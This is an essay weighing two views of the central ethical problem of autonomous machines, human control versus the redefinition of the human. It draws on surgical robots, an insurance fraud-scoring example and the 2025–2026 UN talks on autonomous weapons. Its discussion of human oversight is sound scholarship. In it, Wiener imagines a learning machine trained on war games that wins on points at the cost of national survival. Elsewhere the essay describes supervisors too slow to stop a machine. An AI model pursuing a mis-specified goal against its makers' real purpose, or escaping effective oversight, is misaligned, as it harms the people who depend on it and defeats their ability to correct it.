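# Human Control or the Redefinition of the Human: Which Is the Central Ethical Problem of Autonomous Machines?

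## The two views and the terms they use

An autonomous machine carries out a task, including the choices the task involves, without a person stepping in. Examples include self-driving cars, weapons that find and attack targets, and medical devices that adjust a treatment. People who write about the ethics of these machines disagree about what the main problem is.

On the *control view*, the central problem is machines deciding without enough human control. Some decisions, above all those that can kill or injure, need a person who understands them, can stop them and can answer for them afterwards. A machine cannot answer for anything, so people who hand it such a decision risk a *responsibility gap*, in which the machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early version of this worry. Many campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons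 now hold the view, as do the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They ask for *meaningful human control*, which means that people understand a system well enough, and have enough power over it, to answer for what it does. For the two philosophers, this requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons (*tracking*) and that its acts lead back to a person who understands it and its moral stakes (*tracing*).

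On the *redefinition view*, the central problem is how learning systems change what counts as human, normal or threatening. Before anyone makes a decision, a system trained on past data has already sorted people into the ordinary and the suspicious. That sorting informs the operator's judgment, and giving the operator more power does not change the sorting. The political geographer Louise Amoore, in *On Intuition*, argues that machine learning changes what it means to be human, and doubts that courts can settle matters by finding one person to blame. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2006), in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, shifts the debate from the status of human-like machines to how people come to treat humans and machines as similar or different in practice, and with what consequences.

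Both views could be true of the same machine. They differ on which problem comes first and on whether the usual remedy, giving a person a veto, solves it.

### Autonomy and the loop

The word "autonomy" causes much of the confusion. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, separates a strong sense from a mild one. A strongly autonomous agent arrives at its own plan of life and revises it as it learns. A system is mildly autonomous when people cede significant control to it in some domain, as they do with self-driving cars. Autonomy also comes in degrees. Wheeler builds on Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, who asked how far a system's own history shapes its behaviour, how far that behaviour arises within the system instead of from an outside design, and how far the system can examine and change the mechanisms that steer it.

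*Machine autonomy*, the mild sense, is a system's capacity to carry out a task and make the choices it involves without a person stepping in. *Moral autonomy* is a person's capacity to govern their own conduct by reasons. Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, trace the word "autonomy" to the Greek for "self" and "law" and describe human autonomy as acting on one's own reasons or values without external coercion, though they add that scholars still dispute whether this requires rational self-governance. A system can have a great deal of machine autonomy and no moral autonomy. Many navies use the Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that fires on incoming missiles, and nobody thinks it has reasons of its own. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and attack targets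 without further human intervention, and notes that such weapons have arguably been in service for decades.

Giving up control does not necessarily diminish a person. Wheeler points out that an agent may sensibly do so on purpose, for instance when there is no time to deliberate. The control view must therefore be that people should keep enough control, not all of it. Its holders object when people lose control over decisions they should make themselves, or lose it without noticing.

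Engineers and lawyers describe the amount of human control by where the person stands relative to the machine's "loop" of sensing and acting. With a *human in the loop*, an insulin pump proposes a dose and a nurse must approve it before the pump delivers it. With a human *on the loop*, the pump doses by itself while the nurse watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the pump doses with nobody watching. A weapon that fits Saxon's definition may have a human on the loop or out of it. Even a nurse in the loop may approve every dose without looking, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call *automation bias*.

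### Wiener's warning

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and that its makers can therefore always intervene.

His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It gave numerical weights to factors such as the pieces gained or lost and their mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing and searched the record of past games for the weighting that best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. The programmer had fixed the list of factors, but the program's tactics, and even the weighting of its strategy, surprised the people who played it.

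Wiener then argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and human criticism then comes too late to matter. He compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall. An off switch does not solve the problem, because the person at the switch has to know when to use it. Wiener also drew a comparison with ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because his body sends him no information about the position of his limbs. Someone who supervises a machine too fast to follow is formally on the loop but in practice out of it, because he too lacks the information he needs to act.

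Wiener wrote that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". He expected militaries to use learning machines to program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. The makers of such a machine could not train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener also observed that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and he thought better engineering would not remove this difficulty.

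The warning is mostly about control, and the political theorist Elke Schwarz reads it that way in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*. She goes further, arguing that people who work with fast military systems come to judge moral reasoning by its speed and optimisation, and become less skilled as moral agents. If she is right, a loss of control can end up changing the idea of what a competent person is, and the two views describe stages of one process.

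### The human who is supposed to be in control

A demand for human control assumes some picture of the human. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (1999) describes that picture and its history in *How We Became Posthuman*. She calls it the *liberal humanist subject*, a bounded, rational, self-governing individual who owns their actions. Hayles takes the idea of ownership from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who found in Hobbes and Locke the view that individuals own themselves and their capacities and owe society nothing for them. On this account, freedom is independence from the wills of others. Macpherson noticed that the account is circular, because it treats the self-owning individual as existing before the market and making it possible, when market society produced that individual.

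Feminist scholars had already argued that this supposedly universal human was a white European man, and that the pretence of universality had silenced women. Postcolonial scholars also rejected the idea of a single, consistent identity. Hayles adds that this conception of the human fitted, at best, the fraction of humanity with enough wealth, power and leisure to think of themselves as acting by their own choice.

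Cybernetics challenged the idea of the self-governing individual in a different way. In *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, her chapter on Wiener, Hayles (1999) recalls that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked his students whether a blind man's cane is part of him. If one follows the flow of information, the man and cane form one system, and his skin no longer seems a natural boundary. Wiener did not want this result. He hoped to build machines in the image of the self-governing individual, but his theory of feedback, in which information about an action's results steers the next action, made that individual's boundaries hard to find.

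*Posthumanism* is a family of theories that reject the liberal picture and treat people and their technologies as shaping each other. In Hayles's version, even someone with no implants is an amalgam of different components whose boundaries keep shifting. She is partly arguing against the control view. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had insisted that people must never turn judgment over to computers. Hayles replies that this treats conscious agency as the essence of being human, whereas consciousness was never "in control." She borrows an example from Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on a navy ship. When the steering system suddenly failed, the crew had to work out the ship's position with charts and pocket calculators. By Hutchins's account, the group arrived at a workable procedure before any member understood what it was.

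That is good evidence about thinking but weaker evidence about responsibility. A crew can know more than any one of its sailors, but the navy will still expect the captain to answer for it if the ship runs aground. The demand for control developed alongside a flattering idea of the self but does not depend on it, since someone can want a way to stop a machine without believing in a sovereign will. Hayles herself asks for serious thought about how agency and choice might survive in a posthuman account. A few years later, in *My Mother Was a Computer*, she wrote that computing had spread so far that her contrast between the liberal subject and the posthuman was already becoming a thing of the past.

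Two other theorists supply terms that recur in this debate. Donna Haraway used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to break down the line between human and machine. She also asked who or what has "fully human status", considering children, computer programs and apes alike. Karen Barad, who trained as a physicist, holds that individuals arise from their relations rather than existing before them, so the capacity to act belongs to the relation rather than to any individual.

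Suchman (2016), in *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary*, draws on both views and gives an example that shows what is at stake more clearly than the theory does. A newspaper photograph of a console for armed robots carried a caption about "helping to keep humans away from danger". Here "humans" did not include the people the robots would shoot at. An operator had full control of the robots, so machine autonomy did not cause this omission. Machine learning played no part either, and the habit of leaving some people out of the word "humans" is much older than algorithms.

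Schwarz (2017), in *Hybridity and Humility*, warns that security and ethics are human constructs, and that thinking "after-the-human" may make them obsolete or leave them without a clear referent. Without distinct persons, it is hard to say who was wronged and who must answer for it. She reserves the word "posthumanism" for theories about future beings that are no longer properly human, and the objection is strongest against those theories. Hayles's book offers a reply. It describes the posthuman as the end of a certain conception of the human, not the end of humanity. She replaces that conception with an embodied, mortal creature that depends on a material world. Such a creature can be injured, so there is still someone who can be wronged.

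It is less clear whether ethics can still hold anyone responsible. Posthumanists use the term *distributed agency* for action that comes from people and machines together and cannot be assigned wholly to either. The sociologist Susanne Krasmann, in *Agency*, explains that on this account things can contribute to an outcome without having intentions. Bode and Huelss, in a book on autonomous weapons, use the same term for the danger itself, since decisive parts of the agency will probably lie beyond human reasoning. Kropp and Renner, who write about hospitals, treat it as an open question which principles should guide responsibility when staff, patients, instruments and learning systems act together. Krasmann's position gives some basis for an answer. She denies that either people or machines are autonomous subjects, but she insists that people make the machines, choose the data and can switch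 the machines off.

### From data to a decision

The redefinition view depends on how a learning system sorts people. For example, an insurer that wants to catch false claims might give a program thousands of old claims, each labeled "fraud" or "honest". A *feature* is a measurable pattern in the data that the system uses to sort cases. This program uses two: how many earlier claims the customer has made, and whether the new claim came within 30 days of buying the policy. The program tries different weights for the features until the totals separate the two labels as well as they can, much as Wiener's checkers player searched for the weights that went with winning. It might settle on 0.2 for each earlier claim and 0.4 for a claim within 30 days. The sum is the customer's score. The insurer then picks a *threshold*, the score above which the system treats a case as positive, here as suspected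 fraud.

| Customer | Earlier claims | Within 30 days | Score | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | yes | 0.8 | flag | flag |
| Ben | 3 | no | 0.6 | no flag | flag |
| Carla | 0 | yes | 0.4 | no flag | no flag |

When the insurer lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, Ben becomes a suspect, although neither his behavior nor his score has changed. The company has decided to bother more honest customers to catch more cheats, a decision it could not have made from data alone.

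Real systems use far more features. In a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable weights, the features come from training rather than from a list written by engineers, and they are often numerical patterns that nobody has a name for. Krasmann notes that even the programmers cannot fully see into such processes, and that the systems work without an explanation of why someone might offend. It is enough that a person's data match a pattern in other people's data. In predictive policing, she writes, it can be enough that someone's contacts lead to a person who knows a gun owner. For Amoore, in *The Attentiveness of Machines*, the same play of probabilities and thresholds connects a surgical robot's recognition of an organ with a drone's recognition of a civilian.

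Holders of the control view ask who set Ben's threshold and whether a claims officer can overrule the flag. Holders of the redefinition view focus on the word "suspect", which now means someone who resembles people the insurer once labelled as cheats.

### Two test questions

Two questions help to tell the views apart in a particular case. Neither comes from the literature on either side.

- Would the wrong remain if a competent person had full power to decide?
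- Would it remain if the categories were sound but the machine acted alone?

Suppose the insurer's investigators had always looked hardest at customers with many claims, and had therefore found most of their fraud there. An experienced investigator who learned her trade from those files will probably pursue Ben too, even if she is free to drop his case. He is still wronged with a person in charge, so more human control would not have helped. Now suppose the categories are sound and Ben's claim really does look like fraud, but the program cancels his policy by itself and nobody at the company can explain or reverse it. Ben may still have a complaint, because nobody weighed his side of the story, and better categories would not have changed that.

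In a given case, the answers to both questions can be yes, or both can be no if the harm needed bad categories and an absent human together. The answers depend on terms whose meaning the two camps dispute. Someone persuaded by Amoore will doubt that an official who works from a machine's scores all day is still competent in the required sense, and a defender of human control will ask who, other than a person with authority, could certify that the categories are sound.

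## The surgical robot and the argument that learning machines redefine the human

One of the main examples in Amoore's *Cloud Ethics* (2020) comes from the operating room. She interviewed surgeons who were learning new forms of cancer surgery with the da Vinci, a robot that Intuitive Surgical introduced in 2000. The surgeon sits at a console away from the patient, watches a three-dimensional image from a camera inside the body, and moves two hand controls. Robotic arms repeat the movements with small instruments. In ordinary keyhole surgery, an instrument pivots where it passes through the skin, so its tip moves left when the hand moves right. Engelsberg Ideas' *Surgery and the limits of the robotic ideal* explains that the robot's arms correct for this, so the tip moves in the same direction as the hand.

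In Woznicki's interview *The politics of artificial intelligence* (2018), Amoore described an experienced surgeon who said that cutting out tumours with the robot had changed her sense of where her own agency began and ended. The surgeon did not separate the robot's instruments, or the algorithms behind its software, from her human capacities. In *Cloud Ethics*, a conversation at the UNSW Centre for Ideas, Amoore recalled other surgeons who kept using the word "we". When she asked whether they meant the surgical team, they said they meant the team and the robot. They also experienced their bodies differently, because the turn of the robot's wrist let them reach places inside a patient that they could not reach before.

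Amoore thinks people who want a human in the loop should ask, "Who is this human?" They usually picture a supervisor who stays the same while the machine changes. If Amoore is right, working at the console changes what the supervisor perceives, what she can do and what she counts as her own act, so the machine partly forms the person who is supposed to control it.

### How a gesture becomes data

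The da Vinci records what surgeons do with it, and other software can read the movements of its instruments through its application programming interface. White, Kowalewski and colleagues noted in *SurgTrak* that only a few research centres had access to this data, and they developed an affordable way to track the instruments and capture the video. Intuitive, the manufacturer, first connected its robots to a network in 2007. It now streams data from operations to the cloud and runs machine-learning models on that data to help surgeons see where they could improve.

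Undark's *Surgical Robots Are Surging in Popularity* (2019) reports on a 2017 article in which researchers could tell from a surgical robot's movements, during a stitch or another short task, whether a "novice" or an "experienced" surgeon was at the controls. Software for the newer da Vinci 5 brings this kind of analysis to everyday practice. According to R&D World, it divides the video of an operation into phases, traces each instrument's path and compares the surgeon's times with those of her peers. Intuitive likens the review to an athlete watching "game tape".

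Engineers can also use such records to teach a robot to move by itself. In *imitation learning*, a program learns to copy demonstrations instead of following hand-written rules. SiliconANGLE (2024) described how researchers at Johns Hopkins and Stanford did this with a da Vinci. They gave the program video from cameras on the robot's instruments and data on how the instruments had moved, to teach it to handle a needle, lift tissue and sew.

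In simplified form, the program takes one image from a recording and predicts the next movement. Suppose the surgeon moved the needle 3 millimetres to the left and the program predicts 1 millimetre. The error is 2 millimetres, and the training procedure changes the program's weights slightly to reduce it. After many such changes, the program can produce movements like a surgeon's for new images. The researchers had it predict relative movements, such as "3 millimetres left of here", rather than fixed positions. A relative command still works when the robot's reading of its own position is slightly off.

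The procedure does not require the surgeon's reasons for moving the needle. Amoore told Woznicki that error is merely the gap between an output and a target. Clumsy and wise movements therefore both enter the data as examples to copy, unless someone has sorted the recordings first. According to a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog, the Johns Hopkins computer scientist Gregory Hager and colleagues set out to collect enough data to model what a successful operation is. Such a model depends on human judgment about which operations succeeded.

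### From tumours to targets

Amoore studied machine learning in surgery partly because engineers use the same families of algorithms in autonomous weapons and vehicles. Each layer of a deep neural network does part of the task of recognising an image, and the network can learn to find the edge of a tumour, a face or a territory, depending on its training data. One group of designers Amoore observed had algorithms in use in surgical robots, in systems that recognise people by their walk, and in the detection of online gambling addiction.

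These designers talked of "playing with" a model, or tuning it, until its output came close to the target they had set. A tiny change to the weights in one layer could shift the output greatly. Amoore calls the distance between output and target a "space of play", and she doubts that anyone can make it transparent, because a network may have millions of adjustable values. She therefore has little faith in the common proposal to open the "black box" of an algorithm and hold someone accountable for what is inside.

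Her other example is Dex-Net, an algorithm that learns from a large archive of three-dimensional shapes how a robot can grasp an object. Amoore adds it to her comparison of the organ and the civilian because a robot reaching for a bottle must also pick the bottle out from cluttered data. Google and the US Department of Defense both funded Dex-Net, so the connection is institutional as well as mathematical.

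The connection proves less than Amoore's comparison suggests. A patient has consented to her operation, and the surgeon looks for the edge of the tumour to help her, whereas a person on a drone operator's screen has agreed to nothing. In Dwyer and O'Grady's forum on Amoore's book *Cloud Ethics*, the geographer Emily Gilbert accepted that algorithms are neither good nor bad in themselves, but added that people put them to uses that one might well want to call good or bad, giving the military as her example.

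Amoore asked in reply how anyone can tell the good from the bad when algorithms generate new thresholds of good and bad, normal and anomalous. She thought Google's employees were right to protest against Project Maven, a military programme that used the company's object recognition. But she thought the protest fell far short, because the employees drew a line between war and commerce and left research such as Dex-Net untouched. That is a fair criticism of where they drew the line, but it does not show that no line exists, since a patient's consent to surgery does not depend on any threshold in a network.

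### The argument of *Cloud Ethics*

The book's second chapter, "The Learning Machines", turns the surgeons' remarks into an argument about ethics. Amoore writes by association more than by deduction, but the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. When a person works with a learning machine, the action is composite. It comes from the person, the machine and the many people whose data went into the machine.
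2. Working in the loop changes the human in the loop.
3. Neither the person nor the algorithm can give a full account of itself.
4. Ethics therefore cannot rest on restoring a sovereign human who decides alone and answers for the whole action.

Andrew Dwyer, in the forum, quotes Amoore's remark that the robot's interface contains the "data residue" of past humans and machine movements. A surgeon who uses this data is working with what other surgeons left behind. Amoore calls the result a "composite form of being" (quoted in Jeffery's 2021 review of *Cloud Ethics*), and it includes people who are not in the operating room.

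The claim that the loop changes the human rests on the interviews. Amoore finds the same change among radiologists, who learn to see an anomaly differently when software flags it, and among border guards who work with risk scores. De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues (2021) take a similar approach to health care and ask what it means to exist as a human "in relation" to AI.

Amoore's claim about accounts, in *Doubtful Algorithms*, draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, who holds that people's accounts of themselves are always partial because they have no definitive story of what formed them. On this view, algorithms exposed an opacity that was already present in ethics, since no one has ever had a complete and clear view of their own actions. A neural network makes the difficulty worse because it hides doubt, reducing a huge number of possible paths to one number between 0 and 1, which is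 all the supervisor sees. Amoore calls the human in the loop "an impossible figure" because no one can engage with all the doubts behind that output.

Erin McElroy's summary in *Society and Space* says the chapter locates the problem in the limits of the autonomous human subject, rather than in the common worry that machines will exceed their proper limits. Amoore had explored the same idea earlier, in the talk where she doubted the courts' search for one person to blame, citing Hayles's warning about grafting the posthuman onto the liberal view of the self. Her *Machine learning political orders* (2022) describes machine learning as a reordering of politics.

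Amoore does find something to value in human decisions. When Woznicki raised the philosophy of decision, Amoore asked what is special about a judge setting a sentence or an oncologist choosing a treatment without an algorithm. Both can be wrong. But a person who admits to deciding without certainty leaves room for other outcomes, whereas a "decision support" system makes the difficulty look solved. A defender of human control could accept nearly all of this and add that it is a reason to keep the oncologist in charge.

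### A changed sense of agency

The surgeon told Amoore how her agency felt to her, but such feelings are weak evidence about who is doing what. They also arise with tools that don't learn. Drivers feel the edges of their cars, and Bateson's blind man could have said of his cane what the surgeon said of her robot.

Hager told Mols that a surgeon's hands can manipulate tissue with a precision of 100 micrometres at best, and that a surgeon using a robot can work to within 10. This tenfold gain in precision changes what surgeons can do. But the da Vinci, in ordinary use, does not seem to have changed who decides where to cut. Its arms moved in response to the surgeon's hands, and Umanskiy, Ziesat and colleagues, in *An Information-Rich Technology for Comprehensive Evaluation of the Human-Machine Interaction*, call it a manipulator "fully controlled by a human operator".

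The interview supports the posthumanist claim that tools become part of the person who acts. It gives much less support to the argument about learning machines, because the robot had not learned to cut anything. The algorithms Amoore mentions ran the interface.

The uses of the recorded data are better evidence for her view. If software can sort movements into "novice" and "experienced", a hospital can define a skilled surgeon as one who moves like the people it already counts as experienced. A surgeon who compares her instrument paths with her peers' after each operation will probably start to move more like them. That would change what counts as a competent decision-maker, as the redefinition view predicts, even if no surgeon ever felt merged with a machine. It would also disadvantage good surgeons who move unusually, much as Ben's unusual record of claims disadvantaged him with his insurer.

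It is hard to say how far this has gone. The scoring tools are on the market, but a tool that gives feedback does not necessarily decide who may operate. The older way of judging surgeons could also be unfair. Someone who had experienced it told R&D World about a supervising surgeon who would yell at him in the middle of an operation. Feedback based on measurement may be an improvement, even if it narrows the idea of good technique. Undark raises a different worry, that American health care already measures too much. A federal database listed more than 2,500 metrics that insurers, agencies and others could use to assess the people who provide care.

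### Who answers for a shared action

Jeffery takes Amoore to hold that neither surgeon nor robot can be accountable when an operation goes wrong, because they work in collaboration. As a general principle, this would also excuse the members of an all-human surgical team. But surgery was a shared activity long before robots, and hospitals do not excuse an anaesthetist because a surgeon also took part.

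Suppose a robotic arm drifts and tears an artery. The surgeon had seen a warning and carried on, the hospital had skipped maintenance, and the manufacturer had known of the fault. None of them caused the injury alone, and the action was composite in Amoore's sense. But each did something wrong that a court can identify, and courts regularly divide liability among several parties. In this case, it does not follow that no one is responsible just because no one is responsible for the whole injury.

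The argument is harder to dismiss when nobody has done anything wrong. A robot might learn from thousands of operations, pass its tests, and then make a bad cut that no engineer can trace to any part of the data, while a surgeon who was supervising attentively had half a second to react. This is a responsibility gap, and a court could blame the surgeon only by inventing an error. The law can deal with such gaps by establishing beforehand that someone, perhaps the manufacturer, will pay for the harm without proof of fault. That compensates the patient but does not give her a person who can explain what happened or who deserves blame, and Amoore could reasonably say that the law has then given up on the sovereign decider too.

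Her own position on responsibility is milder than Jeffery's summary of it. At the UNSW Centre for Ideas, she said she understood the wish to locate responsibility or control in the human. She argued that considering the many people inside a system should give us more points at which to think about human responsibility, without reducing that responsibility. On this reading, the people who chose the recordings, labelled them and set the thresholds would be answerable along with the surgeon.

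Neither the surgeon nor the algorithm can give a full account of a decision, but their accounts are partial in different ways. A surgeon cannot explain everything that formed her judgment, but she can say that scar tissue led her to mistake one structure for another. A colleague can check this against the video, and she can be ashamed of the mistake and operate differently next time. Maschewski and Nosthoff (2021) press this point against Amoore in a review of *Cloud Ethics*. They argue that a subject has to bear the burden of a decision in order to decide what cannot be calculated. An algorithm does not feel that burden and gives no answer, so they write that it is literally not *ver-antwortlich*, the German word for "responsible", which contains the word for "answer". They see a category error in Amoore's demand that the algorithm "must carry the weight of its weightings".

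### The critics and Amoore's reply

Most of the book's reviewers share Amoore's dislike of quick technical fixes, but they complain that she leaves injured people with little they can do. Gilbert asked in the forum whether her approach focuses on the design of algorithms and avoids holding them to account for their effects. In the same forum, Pip Thornton wanted the big technology companies at the centre of the analysis, since they own the systems and extract the value. Maschewski and Nosthoff went further and asked who benefits from talk of untraceable responsibility. Silicon Valley firms have insisted for years that their algorithms are proprietary, and they benefit from a theory in which no one clearly wrote the algorithm.

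McElroy makes the practical version of this criticism through the example of tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who organised against their landlord's plan for facial recognition in their building and stopped it. The tenants worked from their own experience and did not need a theory of composite agency. Without rejecting Amoore's philosophy, McElroy wonders what it would look like if it started from such campaigns, and how anyone could map an algorithm's many dispersed authors and reduce the harm they do.

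Amoore writes that an algorithm's doubt is "felt, lived, and sensed". Till Straube, another contributor to the forum, asked what body is supposed to do the feeling. The da Vinci offers an obvious candidate, because the surgeon has hands and the robot has arms, but for learning algorithms in general the idea stays vague. If only the surgeon feels anything, the surgeon's position in the composite is quite unlike that of the other parts.

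In her reply, Amoore agrees that Gilbert's question is important but reframes it. She holds that algorithms cannot be accountable in the sense of providing a clear-sighted account, but that people can obtain partial accounts from them of how they came about. Because every account is partial, there is more than one place to intervene. Helsinki and Amsterdam list the algorithms they use in public registers, which she considers important but insufficient. She also worries that singling out one company as the culprit can let the wider practice spread. When Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software, she first asked which other ways of recognising people would grow behind this appearance of accountability.

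This is a better reply to Thornton than to Gilbert. Amoore is right that a company's withdrawal may change little. But a patient with a torn artery needs to know where to send her complaint, and she cannot learn from a longer list of possible places which one has the power to put things right. Jeffery counts the book's refusal to arrive at policy among its greatest merits, but it is a serious limitation for someone who has to run a hospital.

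### How much the robot does alone

A defender of human control would ask how much the machine in the same operating room does without the surgeon. *SurgVIL* (2026) cites surveys that rank surgical robots from no autonomy, through robot assistance, to full autonomy. A da Vinci in ordinary use ranks at or near the bottom. Robots that have sewn soft tissue, stopped bleeding and moved tissue aside while a person supervised rank higher. These machines often relied on special sensors or planning software.

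Imitation learning offers a more general method. The Surgical Robot Transformer and its successor, SRT-H, learned surgical manipulation tasks on the da Vinci from camera images and relative movements. SRT-H adds a hierarchy in which instructions in ordinary language guide the movements. In May 2026, *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* tested several general-purpose learning methods on "suture following", a junior colleague's job of managing the thread while the surgeon sews. It concluded that robot assistance of this kind is a feasible and clinically meaningful goal.

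By September 2026 researchers had moved from single tasks to an operation inside a living body. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) taught a robot to remove an appendix by keyhole surgery with two arms. The demonstrations came from instruments fitted for recording rather than from a robot, which matters because a shortage of robot recordings has held the field back. *SurgVIL* addresses the same shortage with open-source surgical videos. If both approaches scale, almost any surgeon whose work has been recorded could end up teaching a robot, perhaps without knowing it.

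Robots that learn by imitation are a much harder test of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions than the da Vinci. An ordinary da Vinci easily meets the tracking condition because it follows the surgeon's hands, and so responds to the surgeon's reasons. A robot that has learned by imitation responds to images, and surgeons' reasons affect it only to the extent that they are reflected in the recordings it learned from. If it has learned to remove an appendix and comes across a suspicious growth on the bowel, it may continue with the appendix, whereas a surgeon would stop and consider what the patient had agreed to.

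Tracing responsibility also becomes harder. The person at the console may understand the patient but not the program, the engineers who understand the program have never met the patient, and the surgeons in the training videos understood only their own operations. Amoore's description of an action made from the residue of many people's work is accurate here, more so than it was for the robot her surgeon used. The control view needs that description to work out who should answer for the operation. It also requires that someone be chosen to answer before the operation starts, with enough training and time to intervene.

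Even a well-trained supervisor may find it hard to use that power. In a post for a BMJ blog, Hodson considered what happens when a surgeon disagrees with a learning robot's approach. As long as surgeons programmed robots, human knowledge of surgery exceeded the machine's. But a robot that learns from other robots' operations might surpass any surgeon's understanding, leaving the surgeon with only her intuition and knowledge to set against its data. If she overrides it and the patient dies, she will have to explain why she thought she knew better, which gives her a strong reason not to use her formal right to stop it.

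Hager optimistically told the Johns Hopkins Medicine blog that after a few million patients, a robot would probably have seen 99.99 percent of the variants it was going to encounter. If the remainder means one patient in 10,000, a robot that operates on a million people will encounter 100 whose anatomy is new to it. Suppose it injures one of them because it mistakes an unusual duct for an ordinary one. A competent surgeon with full power to stop the robot would probably have prevented the injury, so on the first of the two test questions this is a problem of control. That answer assumes the surgeon didn't learn anatomy from the robot's own records. If hospitals come to train and grade surgeons on those records, she may make the same mistake.

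## The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

Defenders of human control in surgery want a trained surgeon who can stop the robot in time. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers have made a similar demand about weapons for more than a decade, and they have spelled it out in much more detail. They have had to decide who must understand a weapon, what that person must be able to do to control it, and which weapons nobody should use at all.

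### From "meaningful human control" to a draft text

In 2013 the British government was promising that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, asked what kind of control the government meant and called for *meaningful human control* over individual attacks. Writing for the group in 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from two cases that most people would reject: a machine that applies force with no human control, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation. To exclude both, they asked for predictable technology, accurate information for the user, time to judge and step in, and a system of accountability.

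Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. They created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to agree on the elements of an "instrument", which need not be a binding treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that changed as the talks went on.

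By December 2025 the diplomats were using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), they described a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. The text would prohibit the use of any such weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. For the weapons that remain, states should:

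- keep them under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a person, for instance by learning as it goes;
- ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

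Under the proposed treaty, states should train users, give them understandable interfaces and guard against automation bias. The treaty does not require a person to approve each shot, and most of its measures on control are worded as things states "should" do.

The group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a week of late cuts. Delegates discussed it four days later, as recorded in an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. France listed subjects that still needed work, including limits on a weapon's power to change its own mission.

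In Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The American delegate later praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment", so her request apparently failed. The missing word may matter because software can also control a weapon, and a government could exploit the ambiguity.

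### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the UN secretary-general and the Pope also wanted such rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

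The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted them (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block the rest. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued talking informally to get around its veto. At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, negotiators announced a deal. The 128 member states would "elaborate" an instrument, and the expert group would report back in 2028. It is still undecided whether the rules will be binding. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries in favour had softened their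 positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The campaigners' alternative is to take the issue elsewhere, as the subtitle of the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urges. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the largest military powers did not join the resulting treaties. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, had warned in September that splitting the talks among several forums would deepen the divisions between states.

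The United States opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, summarises a working paper in which the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. It argued that states could adopt and update voluntary rules faster, and that a treaty would create separate law for the countries that ratified it. It also argued that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians.

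Protecting civilians is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, because banning a missile that can recognise a radar and avoid the apartment block beside it could lead to more deaths. But the states that wanted a treaty were working from a text that bans only some of these weapons and restricts the others. The argument that voluntary rules can be adopted quickly is weaker, since a government can also drop them quickly when they become inconvenient.

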